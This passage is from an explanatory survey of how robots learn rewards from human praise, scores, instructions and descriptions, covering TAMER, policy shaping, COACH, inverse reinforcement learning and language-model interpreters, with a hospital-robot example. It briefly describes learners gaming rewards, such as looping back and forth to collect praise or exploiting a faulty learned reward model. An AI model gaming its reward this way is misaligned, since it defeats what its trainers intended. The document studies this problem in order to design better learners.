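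These results don't quite show that people mean their feedback as communication. Someone who intended to reinforce the dog's behaviour but didn't foresee the loop would have given the same scores. Neither experiment used a dog that learned, so nobody had to deal with the consequences. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) reports that when dogs ran standard reinforcement learning, they did go back for more treats, and people kept rewarding them for it.

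Ho, Cushman, Littman and Austerweil took this further in a 2019 paper, *People Teach with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. Sarin and Cushman (2023) report in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback* that, across a series of experiments, dogs that treated human feedback as communication learned the path faster and more efficiently than dogs that treated it as a reward to maximise. For someone designing a robot, this difference matters more than what the teachers intended, because the reward-maximising dogs made worse use of the feedback regardless.

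### TAMER: the teacher has already looked ahead

Three families of algorithms, all more than eight years old, drop the reward reading, and each replaces it with a different one.

Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. The robot learns to predict H(s,a), the score its trainer would give action a in state s, and takes the action with the highest predicted score. They assume that an attentive trainer has already considered where an action leads, so the score roughly reflects the action's long-run value and the robot doesn't need to work out the consequences itself.

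In the simplest version, the prediction Ĥ(s,a) is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the situation and the action. When the trainer gives a score h, the program changes the weights w by

w ← w + α · (h − Ĥ(s,a)) · f,

where f stands for the features and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. If the trainer gives no score, nothing changes, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or be satisfied already.

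In the corridor, a TAMER robot would come to expect +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, so it would go to the door. It avoids the loop by never adding up future scores, but this means the trainer has to do all the thinking ahead. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from 2018, grants that short-sighted learners such as TAMER and the later algorithm COACH may be less prone to undesirable strategies that take several steps to earn a reward. But it warns that the user becomes responsible for avoiding long-term harm, and that the learner has less room to find a clever solution.

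### Policy shaping: right or wrong, probably

In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) treat feedback as a label on the policy itself. "Good" means the action was the right one in that situation. Their algorithm, Advise, allows for mistakes by assuming each label is correct with probability C.

Suppose an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is right as

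P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8, a net count of one gives 0.8 and a net count of two gives 0.94. Further praise brings the figure closer to 1 but never past it. Praise can make the robot more certain that knocking is right, but it doesn't accumulate as reward.

Advise combines this probability with one based on the robot's own experience. According to *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017), the program multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the robot's experience favours entering silently over knocking by 0.7 to 0.3, since knocking takes time, while the nurse's labels put knocking at 0.94 and silent entry at 0.2. The products are 0.28 for knocking and 0.14 for silent entry, so the robot now knocks two times in three. If the nurse had given no labels, the label-based probability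 would be 0.5 for both actions, and the robot would choose based on its own experience alone.

A NeurIPS reviewer objected that counting labels in effect turns them into values. That is a fair description of the arithmetic, but the loop was caused by adding values up over time, and the robot never does that with these values.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) criticises policy-shaping experiments for using a simulated teacher instead of people. However, another survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), cites a 2015 study that validated policy shaping with human trainers.

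### COACH: better than usual

TAMER and Advise treat a score as a judgement of the action alone. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that people also consider the learner's past performance when they score an action.

Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and for two rounds it behaved accordingly. In the third round, every dog avoided the green tiles but took a detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants whose dog had been bad gave the first step of the detour an average of +9.8. Those whose dog had been alright gave it −18.3, and those whose dog had been good gave it −10.8.

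People therefore praised or criticized the same step depending on what the dog had done before, as the advantage reading predicts. The alright dog fits this reading less well. It was doing what it always did, so the advantage of its step was zero, but people gave it a clearly negative score. It scored lower than the good dog, which had got worse, though this difference was not statistically reliable. Perhaps people were comparing the alright dog with the best route as well as with its past, or were annoyed that it had ignored two rounds of criticism. The advantage function is a decent but imperfect approximation of how people give feedback.

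The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this finding is COACH, "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". An actor-critic program has two parts. The actor is the policy, and the critic calculates after each step how much better or worse things went than expected. On average, the critic's output equals the advantage. If people already supply something like the advantage, they can replace the critic. The update is

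Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a).

Here f is the person's score, θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, and ∇π(s,a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Dividing by π(s,a) corrects for the extra feedback the robot receives on actions it takes more often.

The forward-looking robot at the desk chooses the corridor with a probability of 0.78. With a learning rate of 0.5, a score of +1 for choosing the corridor raises that probability to about 0.82, while a score of −1 for choosing the isolation room raises it from 0.78 to about 0.89. The criticism has more effect because the robot is less likely to choose the isolation room.

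Under this rule, a teacher can praise a clumsy attempt now and criticise the same attempt next week, once the robot can do better. A teacher can also stop praising a habit that has become reliable, because a score of zero does not change the robot's behaviour.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. People take between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds to react, and in that time the robot takes another 6 to 24 actions. The program therefore credited each score from the trainer to the action six steps earlier and, with fading strength, to the actions before it. The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, including following a ball and going back and forth between two objects. The trainer was one of the researchers, so the demonstration doesn't show whether a non-expert, such as a nurse, could get the same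 results.

TAMER learned only the three simplest behaviours on the same robot, and tended to forget them. The update rule explains why. Suppose a burst of praise has taught the robot to predict feedback of 8 for staying near the ball, while it predicts 5 for moving forward. The robot stays, and the trainer gives a single +1. The error is 1 − 8 = −7, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the prediction for staying falls to 4.5. That is now lower than the prediction for moving forward, so the robot moves forward even though it was just praised for staying. MacGlashan and colleagues could produce this effect reliably.

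| Reading of "+1" | Algorithm | What repeated praise does | What silence does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward to collect | Standard reinforcement learning | Gives the robot a reason to come back for more | Counts as zero reward, so the behaviour fades |
| The action's long-run value | TAMER | Moves the prediction towards the latest score, up or down | Nothing |
| The action was right | Policy shaping (Advise) | Makes the robot more certain | Nothing |
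| An advantage | COACH | Makes the action more likely each time | Nothing |

Later researchers mostly extended these algorithms to richer inputs. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, adapted TAMER to high-dimensional states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a version of COACH that learns from raw pixels in Minecraft. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, extended policy shaping to continuous states, but tested it only in simulation.

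Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, asked what happens when the designer misinterprets the trainer's feedback. They found that the original COACH ignores the discount factor, so it may settle on a distant reward when a smaller one nearby would be worth more. Their variant, E-COACH, weights each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the start of the attempt. They proved that it converges whether the scores are rewards, advantages or right-or-wrong labels, though possibly only to a policy that no small change would improve. TAMER did badly in their simulations when the scores were immediate rewards, because neither the scores nor the algorithm then took later rewards into account. The trainers in these simulations were programs that gave only one kind of feedback, whereas half of the people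 training dogs rewarded correct moves and the other half mostly rewarded permitted ones.

### What else a learner can infer from praise

*Social is special* argues on theoretical grounds that praise should work differently from other rewards. An animal looking for honey can only find out which paths lead there by trying them. A teacher may already know the way, so a learner that takes the teacher's praise as information about the value of a path can skip the exploration. If the learner instead takes praise as a reward in itself, it learns only that it gets rewarded at that spot.

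A learner can also use praise or criticism of one action to judge others. Ho and colleagues imagine a toddler whose mother scolds him for climbing onto a chair, from which he could get onto the kitchen counter, where there is a butcher's knife. If he asks himself why she objected, he can work out that climbing onto the counter and playing with the knife are bad ideas too. He learns nothing about the knife if he treats the scolding as merely an unpleasant event. Likewise, a learner that knows its teacher rewards only the best action can infer from one reward that none of the alternatives was better.

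These inferences are difficult because the learner has to recognise which reactions are meant as feedback and guess the teacher's plan. Classmates may laugh when someone passes gas, for example, without meaning to encourage it. Ho and colleagues argue that this difficulty explains why people reward and punish each other much more than other animals do. They concede that the evidence for these abilities is circumstantial, because most of it comes from research on how children imitate, not how they respond to praise. A robot with a feedback button can easily recognise feedback, but it still has to work out why the feedback was given.

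Sarin and Cushman studied how teachers use praise and criticism. Each of their 243 participants helped a learner find one target among 64 objects that differed in six features, such as shape, colour and pattern. The target was worth 100 points and every other object was worth 1. Participants could only rate the learner's choices, from "very bad" (−2) to "very good" (+2).

The learner was a program. Its first choice had nothing in common with the target, its second had the right shape, and its third had the right shape and colour. The fourth choice always had two features right, but which two depended on the condition:

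| Correct features in the fourth choice | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Shape (right twice before) and pattern (new) | −0.27 |
| Colour (right once before) and pattern (new) | −0.93 |
| Tone and pattern (both new) | −1.32 |

All three choices were worth one point and were equally close to the target. None was closer than the third choice had been, so a simple measure of improvement would also have rated them equally. Sarin and Cushman conclude that the teachers were responding to what each choice revealed about the learner's beliefs. Keeping the right shape suggested that the learner had understood the earlier feedback. Teachers marked down a learner that dropped both shape and colour because it seemed not to have understood that feedback, even though it had found two new correct features. Rewarding the new discoveries would in principle have conveyed more information, but the teachers seemed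 to want common ground first.

The ratings also have a simpler explanation. Shape and colour are easy to notice, as Sarin and Cushman acknowledge, and tone is not. Teachers who cared most about shape and then about colour would have produced the same order of ratings without thinking about the learner's beliefs. The experiment needs repeating with the features swapped. If the original interpretation holds, a low score from a nurse might mean "you've forgotten what I told you yesterday", which none of the three algorithms can represent.

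### The case for treating praise as reward

Treating praise and criticism as reward has had some successes. MacGlashan and colleagues mention a controller for a prosthetic arm and a program that learned from many users how to behave in an online chat room. However, the chat-room researchers reported problems when users gave less feedback over time.

Treating feedback as reward provably works when the teacher gives 1 for every correct action and 0 for every incorrect one. Shah and colleagues point out that a learner that always acts correctly then collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, and any mistake removes a term from this sum. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, will therefore find exactly the behaviour the teacher wants.

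But the proof holds only if the feedback continues forever. If it stops at Ms. Jones's door, going straight there earns 1.9, while stepping back and forth earns 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. Scoring correct actions 0 and incorrect ones −1 solves this, because the best possible total is then 0, and only a robot that never makes a mistake can get it. Training a nurse to score this way should be feasible, since Cakmak and Thomaz got people to adopt better teaching strategies by explaining them. This scoring would also suit prohibitions, where silence should mean that an action is allowed. However, if the nurse looked away, the robot would treat everything it did as approved.

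The best argument for reading feedback as reward is that it lets the robot adapt when the environment changes. If a desk moves, a robot that has learned a reward function can plan a new route, whereas the label "turn left at the desk" becomes useless. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes VI-TAMER, a later version of TAMER that plans in this way. It still learns to predict the human's scores, but then looks for the behaviour with the highest total predicted score, using a discount factor close to 1. The robot therefore looks ahead itself, which TAMER had left to the trainer. This approach also brings back the risk of loops and requires a model of how the environment works.

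*Social is special* describes another situation where rewards are useful. If a hive only sometimes contains bees, an animal may need many visits to learn how risky it is. A teacher who scolds it mildly on every visit, whether or not there are bees, conveys the average danger much sooner. A nurse could do the same for a room that is only occasionally infectious.

### When the teacher leaves

A robot that behaves well only for praise has no reason to continue once the praise stops, but children often do continue. Ho and colleagues give the example of a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys, and suggest that she may come to find sharing rewarding in itself. She would then have adopted part of her father's reward function, and could look for new ways to share when he isn't there.

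Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) turned this idea into a program in *Value Internalization*. Their learner moves around a 5×5 grid with three obstacles. A simulated caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square, and each step forward subtracts 0.045. After 6,000 attempts, the caregiver leaves permanently. An ordinary reinforcement learner then stops going to the square, and its performance soon drops to zero, because moving still reduces its reward and reaching the square no longer adds to it.

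The second learner has an additional neural network, which uses the caregiver's rewards as training data and learns to predict the reward for any action in any situation. When the caregiver leaves, these predictions take the place of the missing rewards. The learner's total reward is

U = R_e + P · R_s + (1 − P) · R_i,

where R_e comes from the environment, R_s from the caregiver and R_i from the internal model, and P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. This learner kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

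It could also keep learning without the caregiver. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it with one obstacle on the grid, then removed the caregiver and gave it grids with five. It did significantly better than a copy with a frozen policy, and about as well as one that still received the real rewards. Predicting whether an action deserves a reward is easier than planning a whole route, so the internal model can work on a new layout before the policy does. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner only when a second character reached the square, and the learner first had to move a boulder out of that character's way. The learner kept helping after the caregiver left.

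TAMER also keeps its model of the trainer's scores when the trainer is absent, but uses it only to pick the next action with the highest predicted score. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner maximises the reward its model predicts over the long run. They compare their method to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a reward model on people's ratings of a language model's answers, then uses it to tune the language model.

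Maximising the reward from a learned model is risky when the model is poor. When the researchers trained the internal model on a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but it reached the square less often, because it had found a loop to which its faulty model assigned high reward. The researchers suggest that a learner is ready for independence when the improvement in its internal model would no longer justify another round of feedback. A hospital could use the same rule to decide when a nurse can stop supervising a robot, if it could measure that improvement.

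The simulated caregiver was also unusually easy to learn from, because it rewarded only the final result. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a person would more naturally praise the learner for picking up the boulder, and that their program would then treat moving boulders as the goal. The same problem would arise with the people who trained dogs to stay out of the garden. A learner that accurately internalised their scores would probably keep walking the circuit for rewards, even after the trainers had left.

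## What an instruction tells the learner

A score is hard to interpret because the robot must guess what the number measures. An instruction is easier to follow at first, but the robot needs the reason behind it when circumstances change. When a nurse tells a hospital robot to go around by the corridor, the robot can simply obey, but if the corridor is closed the next day or the robot sets out from somewhere else, it needs to know why the nurse wanted it to go around.

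Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard way to look for the reason behind an action or instruction. It starts with an action that somebody took or named, assumes that the action was probably good, and searches for reward functions that would make it good, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for good actions.

### From an action back to a reward

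"Probably a good one" needs a formula. A common choice is to apply the softmax policy to the nurse instead of the robot. A nurse with reward function R then names action a in state s with probability

P(a|s,R) = exp(β · Q_R(s,a)) / Σ exp(β · Q_R(s,b)),

where Q_R(s,a) is the value of the action if R is the true reward function, and β measures the nurse's reliability. At β = 0 the nurse names actions at random, and at a high β almost always the best one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each reward function after the instruction:

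P(R|a,s) ∝ P(a|s,R) · P(R),

where P(R) is how plausible the robot found R beforehand. (Hsiung and colleagues train their reward function with an instruction loss of this general kind.)

Suppose the robot considers four reward functions, all with a reward of +10 for the delivery and a discount factor of 0.9, as before. In the first, only the delivery matters, so the route through the isolation room is worth 9 and the corridor 7.29. With β = 1, a nurse with these rewards would name the corridor only 15% of the time.

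The other three each give a different reason for going around. The room may be forbidden, with a penalty of 3 for entering. The nurse may like the robot to use the corridor, with a bonus of 3 for doing so. Or a patient in the isolation room may be asleep today, and the penalty of 3 applies only until she wakes up. Each puts the corridor ahead by 1.29, so a nurse would name it 78% of the time.

| Why go around? | Probability of the instruction | Best route once the patient is awake | Best route if the corridor is closed and a garden path is just as long |
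|---|---|---|---|
| The room is forbidden | 0.78 | Corridor | Garden |
| The corridor is preferred | 0.78 | Corridor | Isolation room |
| A patient is asleep today | 0.78 | Isolation room | Garden, until she wakes up |

If all four reward functions were equally plausible at first, the instruction lowers the probability that only the delivery matters from 25% to 6%, and a second identical instruction lowers it to about 1%. But the other three remain equally likely, however often the nurse repeats the instruction.

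Researchers have known about this ambiguity from the start. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. This set always includes the function that is zero everywhere, since it makes all actions equally good. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about someone's optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward. Their remedy for people whose choices are somewhat random is to observe them acting on the same reward function with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. On the ward, an instruction given while the corridor is closed would distinguish between the first two explanations in the table.

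A robot doesn't always need the right explanation. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their learner performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even if it never recovers that function. In the example, the robot goes down the corridor today under all three explanations. They lead to different actions only when conditions change, which happens most days on a hospital ward.

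The inference also depends on the formula for how people choose. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists three standard models. The first is the formula above, known as Boltzmann rationality. Another assumes that people always act optimally, and the third assumes that they vary their choices as much as they can while still earning rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice of model as a separate difficulty from the ambiguity, because the real relationship between preferences and behaviour is very complex. For example, a nurse may say "go around" out of habit, and the robot will infer a reason the nurse never had.

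### What a description adds

The nurse could avoid much of this guesswork by describing what matters. Suppose the robot judges its options by two features, quiet and fast. Each feature has a whole-number weight from −2 to 2, so there are 25 possible pairs of weights. An option's value is the sum of its features' weights. Tonight the robot can take a quiet, slow route or a fast, noisy one.

"Take the quiet option" shows only that quiet outweighs fast, which leaves ten pairs. Quiet might be good, or it might be bad but less bad than fast. The next day a technician fits soft wheels that let the robot be quiet and fast at once, and it must choose between making the trip with them and staying where it is, which is worth zero. Four of the ten pairs make the trip worth more than zero, four make it worth less, and two make it worth exactly zero, so the instruction doesn't help the robot make this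 choice.

The description "Quiet is worth +2" leaves five possible pairs of values for quiet and fast. In each pair, the quiet route is at least as good as the fast one, so the description also gives the learner enough information to choose the quiet route tonight. An option that is both quiet and fast is worth at least zero, since fast can subtract no more than 2.

Descriptions also have drawbacks. People on a ward don't speak in values like "+2", so the robot has to convert "waking patients is very bad" into a number or store it as an explicit rule. A description of one feature may also fail to single out the best action when there are many options, while an instruction always can. Sumers and colleagues found in simulations that instructions become more useful as the number of available actions grows.

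### Thinking about the patches to come

In Sumers and colleagues' mushroom task, a guide has to weigh these drawbacks. The guide accompanies a tourist to one patch of three mushrooms, and the tourist may then visit other patches alone. A mushroom's value depends on its colour and texture: green is worth +2, blue −2, spotted +1 and striped −1, while red and solid are worth nothing. The three colours and three textures make nine kinds of mushroom and 84 possible patches.

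The model assumes that the guide wants the tourist to do well over the whole trip. If the trip covers H patches, the usefulness of a message is

U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future.

U_present is the reward the tourist can expect from the patch in front of them after hearing the message. U_future is the same expectation averaged over all possible patches, because the guide can't know which ones the tourist will visit later.

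Suppose a patch has a spotted red mushroom (+1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). A tourist told "Take the spotted red one" earns 1 here. In later patches, the tourist can follow that instruction only if there is a spotted red mushroom and otherwise picks at random, earning 0.25 on average. A tourist told "Green is +2" has to pick at random in the first patch, because no mushroom there is green, and earns −0.67 on average. In later patches, that tourist earns about 1.28.

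| Patches on the trip | "Take the spotted red one" | "Green is +2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The guide should give the instruction for a trip of one or two patches and the description for anything longer. By the same logic, a nurse walking beside the robot should probably instruct it, while a nurse about to leave it alone for the night should probably describe what matters.

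Sumers and colleagues tested whether people follow this logic by having participants play the guide. They recruited 119 people online and kept the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists on trips of one, two or four patches, choosing from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions. The guides never saw what the tourists did with their advice.

The guides gave 1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions. They preferred instructions when the tourist would visit only one patch and descriptions when the tourist would visit more. The shift between one patch and two was much clearer than the shift between two and four. At least 93 of the 99 guides used both kinds of message. How much the learner will have to do alone therefore influences how people teach, as do the robot's errors and progress, although the guides in this experiment had no learner to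 react to.

### Reading between the lines

A listener that knows how guides choose their messages can work backwards from the message to the rewards, much as inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from an action. It also has to guess how far ahead the guide was thinking. For weights w, patch s and message u, Sumers and colleagues' listener calculates

P(w|s,u) ∝ P(w) · Σ P(H) · P(u|w,s,H),

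where the sum runs over possible trip lengths H, and a guide's probability of choosing a message grows exponentially with its usefulness U. An instruction suggests that the guide was thinking mainly about this patch, so the listener should be careful about applying it elsewhere. A description suggests a longer view.

The researchers gave all 2,772 messages to several such listeners and to a literal one, which obeys instructions and believes descriptions but infers nothing further. They measured the average reward each would earn in later patches, where picking at random would earn 0 and knowing every weight would earn 1.75. They also let each listener continue learning by trial and error for 25 mushrooms and added up how much reward it lost compared with always picking the best one.

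| Listener | Average reward in later patches | Reward lost over 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| Hears no advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the number of patches | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers the number of patches | 0.94 | 9.55 |

After a single message, the best listener therefore scored a little over halfway between random picking and perfect knowledge. Nearly all the benefit of inferring more than the literal meaning came from instructions. The listener that infers the trip length earned 0.42 more per instruction than the literal listener, and 0.07 less per description.

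The listener does worse on descriptions because it allows for exaggeration, but real guides almost always told the truth. A guide who only wanted tourists to do well would say that spots are worth +2, instead of the true +1, to push tourists harder towards spotted mushrooms. A listener that believed descriptions and reasoned only about instructions would have earned about 0.98.

Following instructions literally causes trouble later. Sumers and colleagues report that 57% of the instructions named a suboptimal action. Their literal listener, once told to take solid green mushrooms, has to keep taking them even after it learns that spotted green ones are probably worth more. A robot that treats "go around" as a permanent order has the same problem when someone moves the isolation room.

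Each of these choices involved a single step from a menu and used words everyone already understood. A robot on a ward has to plan several steps ahead and handle whatever people say.

### Learning from whatever people type

*Learning Rewards From Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment that paired 208 people as teachers and learners in a ten-level game. On each level the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see what the shapes were worth. After each level the teacher could send the learner any message they liked, instead of choosing from a menu.

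The teachers gave evaluative feedback ("Keep it up excellent") in 63% of rounds, descriptions ("I think Yellow is bad") in 34%, and corrective feedback ("Top left would have been better"), which the researchers call imperative, in 6%. Imperatives were probably rare because each level offered 124 combinations of objects, and saying which colour is good takes fewer words than describing the best combination. Teachers mostly described at first and turned to praise as the learners' scores improved. When learners did badly on the sixth level, the trend reversed.

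To learn from such messages, a program splits each one into the features it concerns and a sentiment, a number for how positive the message is. Praise concerns all the features of what the learner just did. "Top left would have been better" concerns the features of the objects in that corner, and "Yellow is bad" concerns yellow alone. The program then uses linear regression to look for feature weights that explain the sentiments.

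Suppose the nurse praises a trip that was equally quiet and fast, and the program scores the praise at 15. With the settings Sumers and colleagues chose, the program raises the weights on both features from 0 to 14.4, although the nurse may have cared only about the quiet. If the nurse instead says "quiet is good" with the same sentiment, the weight on quiet rises to 14.7 and the weight on fast stays at 0.

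The researchers built three learners. The literal one works as just described. The pragmatic one also assumes that a remark with no clear sentiment, such as "pink circles", is a recommendation, and that features the teacher doesn't mention are not worth pursuing. The third is a small neural network trained on the human pairs' games to predict the rewards directly from the teacher's words and the learner's behaviour. Another 148 people then each taught one of the three learners.

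| Learner | Average share of the highest possible score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic | 42.8% |
| Human (from the original pairs) | 44.3% |

The pragmatic learner did nearly as well as the humans, who also saw their scores after each level. In a separate test, Sumers and colleagues gave the programs only one form of feedback. The pragmatic learner reached 58.2% on new levels from descriptions alone, compared with 31.7% from imperatives alone. The corpus contained few imperatives, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction fits the example of quiet and fast.

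Both learners could have trouble with norms. The neural network mishandled negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data, but a nurse might well express a prohibition as "waking patients is bad." The pragmatic learner's assumption about unmentioned features works in a game about collecting valuable objects, but a nurse who says "be quiet" still wants the robot to follow the rule about the isolation room. A robot that lowered the weight of every feature the nurse didn't mention could lose that rule while learning to be quiet.

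### Language models as interpreters

The 2021 programs used hand-written lists of words to recognise colours and corners. Language models can replace these lists, and recent systems use these models to interpret words and actions together.

The system in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) keeps the logic of inverse reinforcement learning. For each possible goal, it uses a language model to estimate how likely a person with that goal would be to give the instruction, then combines these estimates with evidence from the person's actions. In simulated households and a world of doors and keys, it identified goals much more accurately than a language model that interpreted the instructions literally.

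*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) deals with instructions that leave out a key detail. In the experiments, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person, and a demonstrator says only "Stay away". A language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the demonstrator was avoiding. It marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter, and training penalises the reward function for depending on the others. With clear instructions, the method needed on average 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an earlier one that used language without this filter.

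In tests where the person cared about a single object, the language model's suggestions included the right completion of a vague instruction 76.4% of the time. That is useful, but a robot that misreads about one prohibition in four is not ready to work on a hospital ward. Hwang and colleagues also trained the reward function on the most accurate of five rounds of completions, so their results for vague instructions are somewhat better than a typical round would give.

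Spoken correction is closer to what a nurse would do. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, let people correct a simulated car by turning the steering wheel and speaking at the same time. A language model works out which features the words concern, how their weights should change, and how confident it is. The program then updates each weight by

change = (σ² · ΔΦ + μ) / (Λ · σ² + 1).

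ΔΦ is how much the person's steering changed the feature, μ is the change the language model proposes, and σ² is the uncertainty of that proposal. A higher Λ keeps the weight closer to its old value, and Λ is high for features that the words don't concern. With Λ = 1, a confident reading of the words (σ² = 0.1) gives 0.09 · ΔΦ + 0.91 · μ, which depends mostly on the words, while an uncertain reading (σ² = 9) gives 0.9 · ΔΦ + 0.1 · μ, which depends mostly on the steering.

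Fifteen non-experts taught the car a behaviour that the researchers had shown them. The combined method recovered the intended weights more accurately than steering or language alone, and participants preferred it to both. When one person said "stay away" while mistakenly steering towards the obstacle, the program did not learn to steer towards it.

In simulation, language alone had done almost as well as the combination, because the simulated remarks referred directly to the car's features. Real people gave instructions like "move to the right lane". QuickLAP treats language as information about feature weights, so it gets little from such instructions and relies on the steering instead. A program that inferred why someone would want the right lane, as the mushroom listener does with its guide's instructions, might learn more. Abi Nader and colleagues leave for future work spoken corrections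 without any physical input, such as those from a nurse calling across the ward, who can't push the robot.

Language models have made it much easier to turn everyday speech into rewards, but the speech is still ambiguous. The program now resolves the ambiguity using the language model's estimate of what people usually mean. *Reward-Zero* (2026) lists the remaining problems with rewards derived from language: the words may not match what the robot observes, the language model may have hidden biases, and someone has to check that the robot can't earn the reward without doing what the person wanted. QuickLAP also adjusts only features that its designers defined in advance. If the robot has no feature for isolation rooms, it has no weight to change, however well the nurse explains the rule.

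## Learning one reward function from instruction and evaluation

Nearly nine in ten teachers in *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* used both instruction and evaluation, so a robot needs a way to store the two kinds of data together. In the algorithm that Hsiung and colleagues published in 2022, the robot adjusts a single reward function after every instruction and every score. If it kept a list of instructions and a table of scores instead, the two might conflict, and neither would be much use in a part of a hospital ward where no nurse had taught it.

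Earlier systems often used the two kinds of teaching one after the other. Hsiung and colleagues mention IRL-TAMER, which first learns from demonstrations and then fine-tunes using a trainer's scores. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) did combine instructions with evaluative feedback, and the instructions sped up learning by 80% in an object-sorting task, but the robot also had to work out what each instruction meant. The 2022 algorithm avoids that problem because each instruction is given to the robot as one of its own actions.

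### The learning loop

The robot's reward function gives a weight to each feature of a place. On the ward, a feature might be the type of room. In the experiments, it is the colour of a square, and the robot receives that colour's weight as its reward whenever it enters the square.

The robot begins each round by planning with its current weights. It calculates the value of every action as

Q(s,a) = R + γ · Σ T(s′|s,a) · Σ π(b|s′) · Q(s′,b),

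where R is the reward for the square it enters and π is the softmax of the Q-values themselves. This calculation is the softmax Bellman operator. The ordinary Bellman operator assumes that the robot will take the best action at every later step. The softmax version averages over the actions the robot might take, weighted by their probabilities. At the desk, with the corridor worth 7.29 and the isolation room 6, the ordinary operator gives the desk a value of 7.29 and the softmax operator gives it 7.01.

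Because the average makes the whole plan smooth, a program can calculate how a slight change in any weight would alter the probability of any action, even if the weight belongs to a square ten moves away. Taking the best action instead would make this calculation break down wherever two actions were tied. However, according to *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018), the operator isn't a contraction at some settings of the softmax, so applying it repeatedly is not guaranteed to converge to a single answer. The gap between it and the ordinary operator also shrinks exponentially as the softmax becomes sharper. Multiplying the Q-values by 2 inside the softmax cuts the gap at the desk from 0.28 to 0.09, and multiplying them by 5 cuts it to 0.002.

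Next the robot picks an action at random according to these probabilities. The teacher replies with either an action or a score, and the robot updates its weights and plans again.

How it changes them depends on the reply. If the teacher names action a′ in state s, the robot raises

log π(a′|s),

the logarithm of the probability that it would take that action. It keeps earlier instructions in memory and tries to make all of them likely together. (The paper's title speaks of "demonstration", but the teacher names one action at a time. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) scores whole demonstrations by multiplying softmax probabilities of this kind together.)

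If the teacher gives the score f to the action a that the robot took, the robot lowers the loss

−f · log π(a|s).

With f = +1, lowering this loss is the same as raising log π(a|s). An instruction therefore acts like a score of +1 for an action the robot may not have taken. A score of −1 reverses the change, a score of +2 doubles it, and a score of zero leaves the policy unchanged.

The scoring rule has the same form as the update in COACH, because the slope of log π is the slope of π divided by π. But COACH changes the policy directly, whereas this robot changes its rewards and derives a new policy from them, so what it learns at one desk can affect its route from another.

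### One update by hand

Suppose the robot can enter room A, B or C, each with its own weight. All three weights are 0, the step size is 1, and the robot doesn't look ahead, so the value of entering a room is that room's weight. It enters each room with probability one third.

The slope of log π(A) is 1 − π(A) for the weight of A and, for the weight of each other option, the negative of that option's probability. If the nurse says "Enter room A", the weights become 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33, and the probabilities become about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21.

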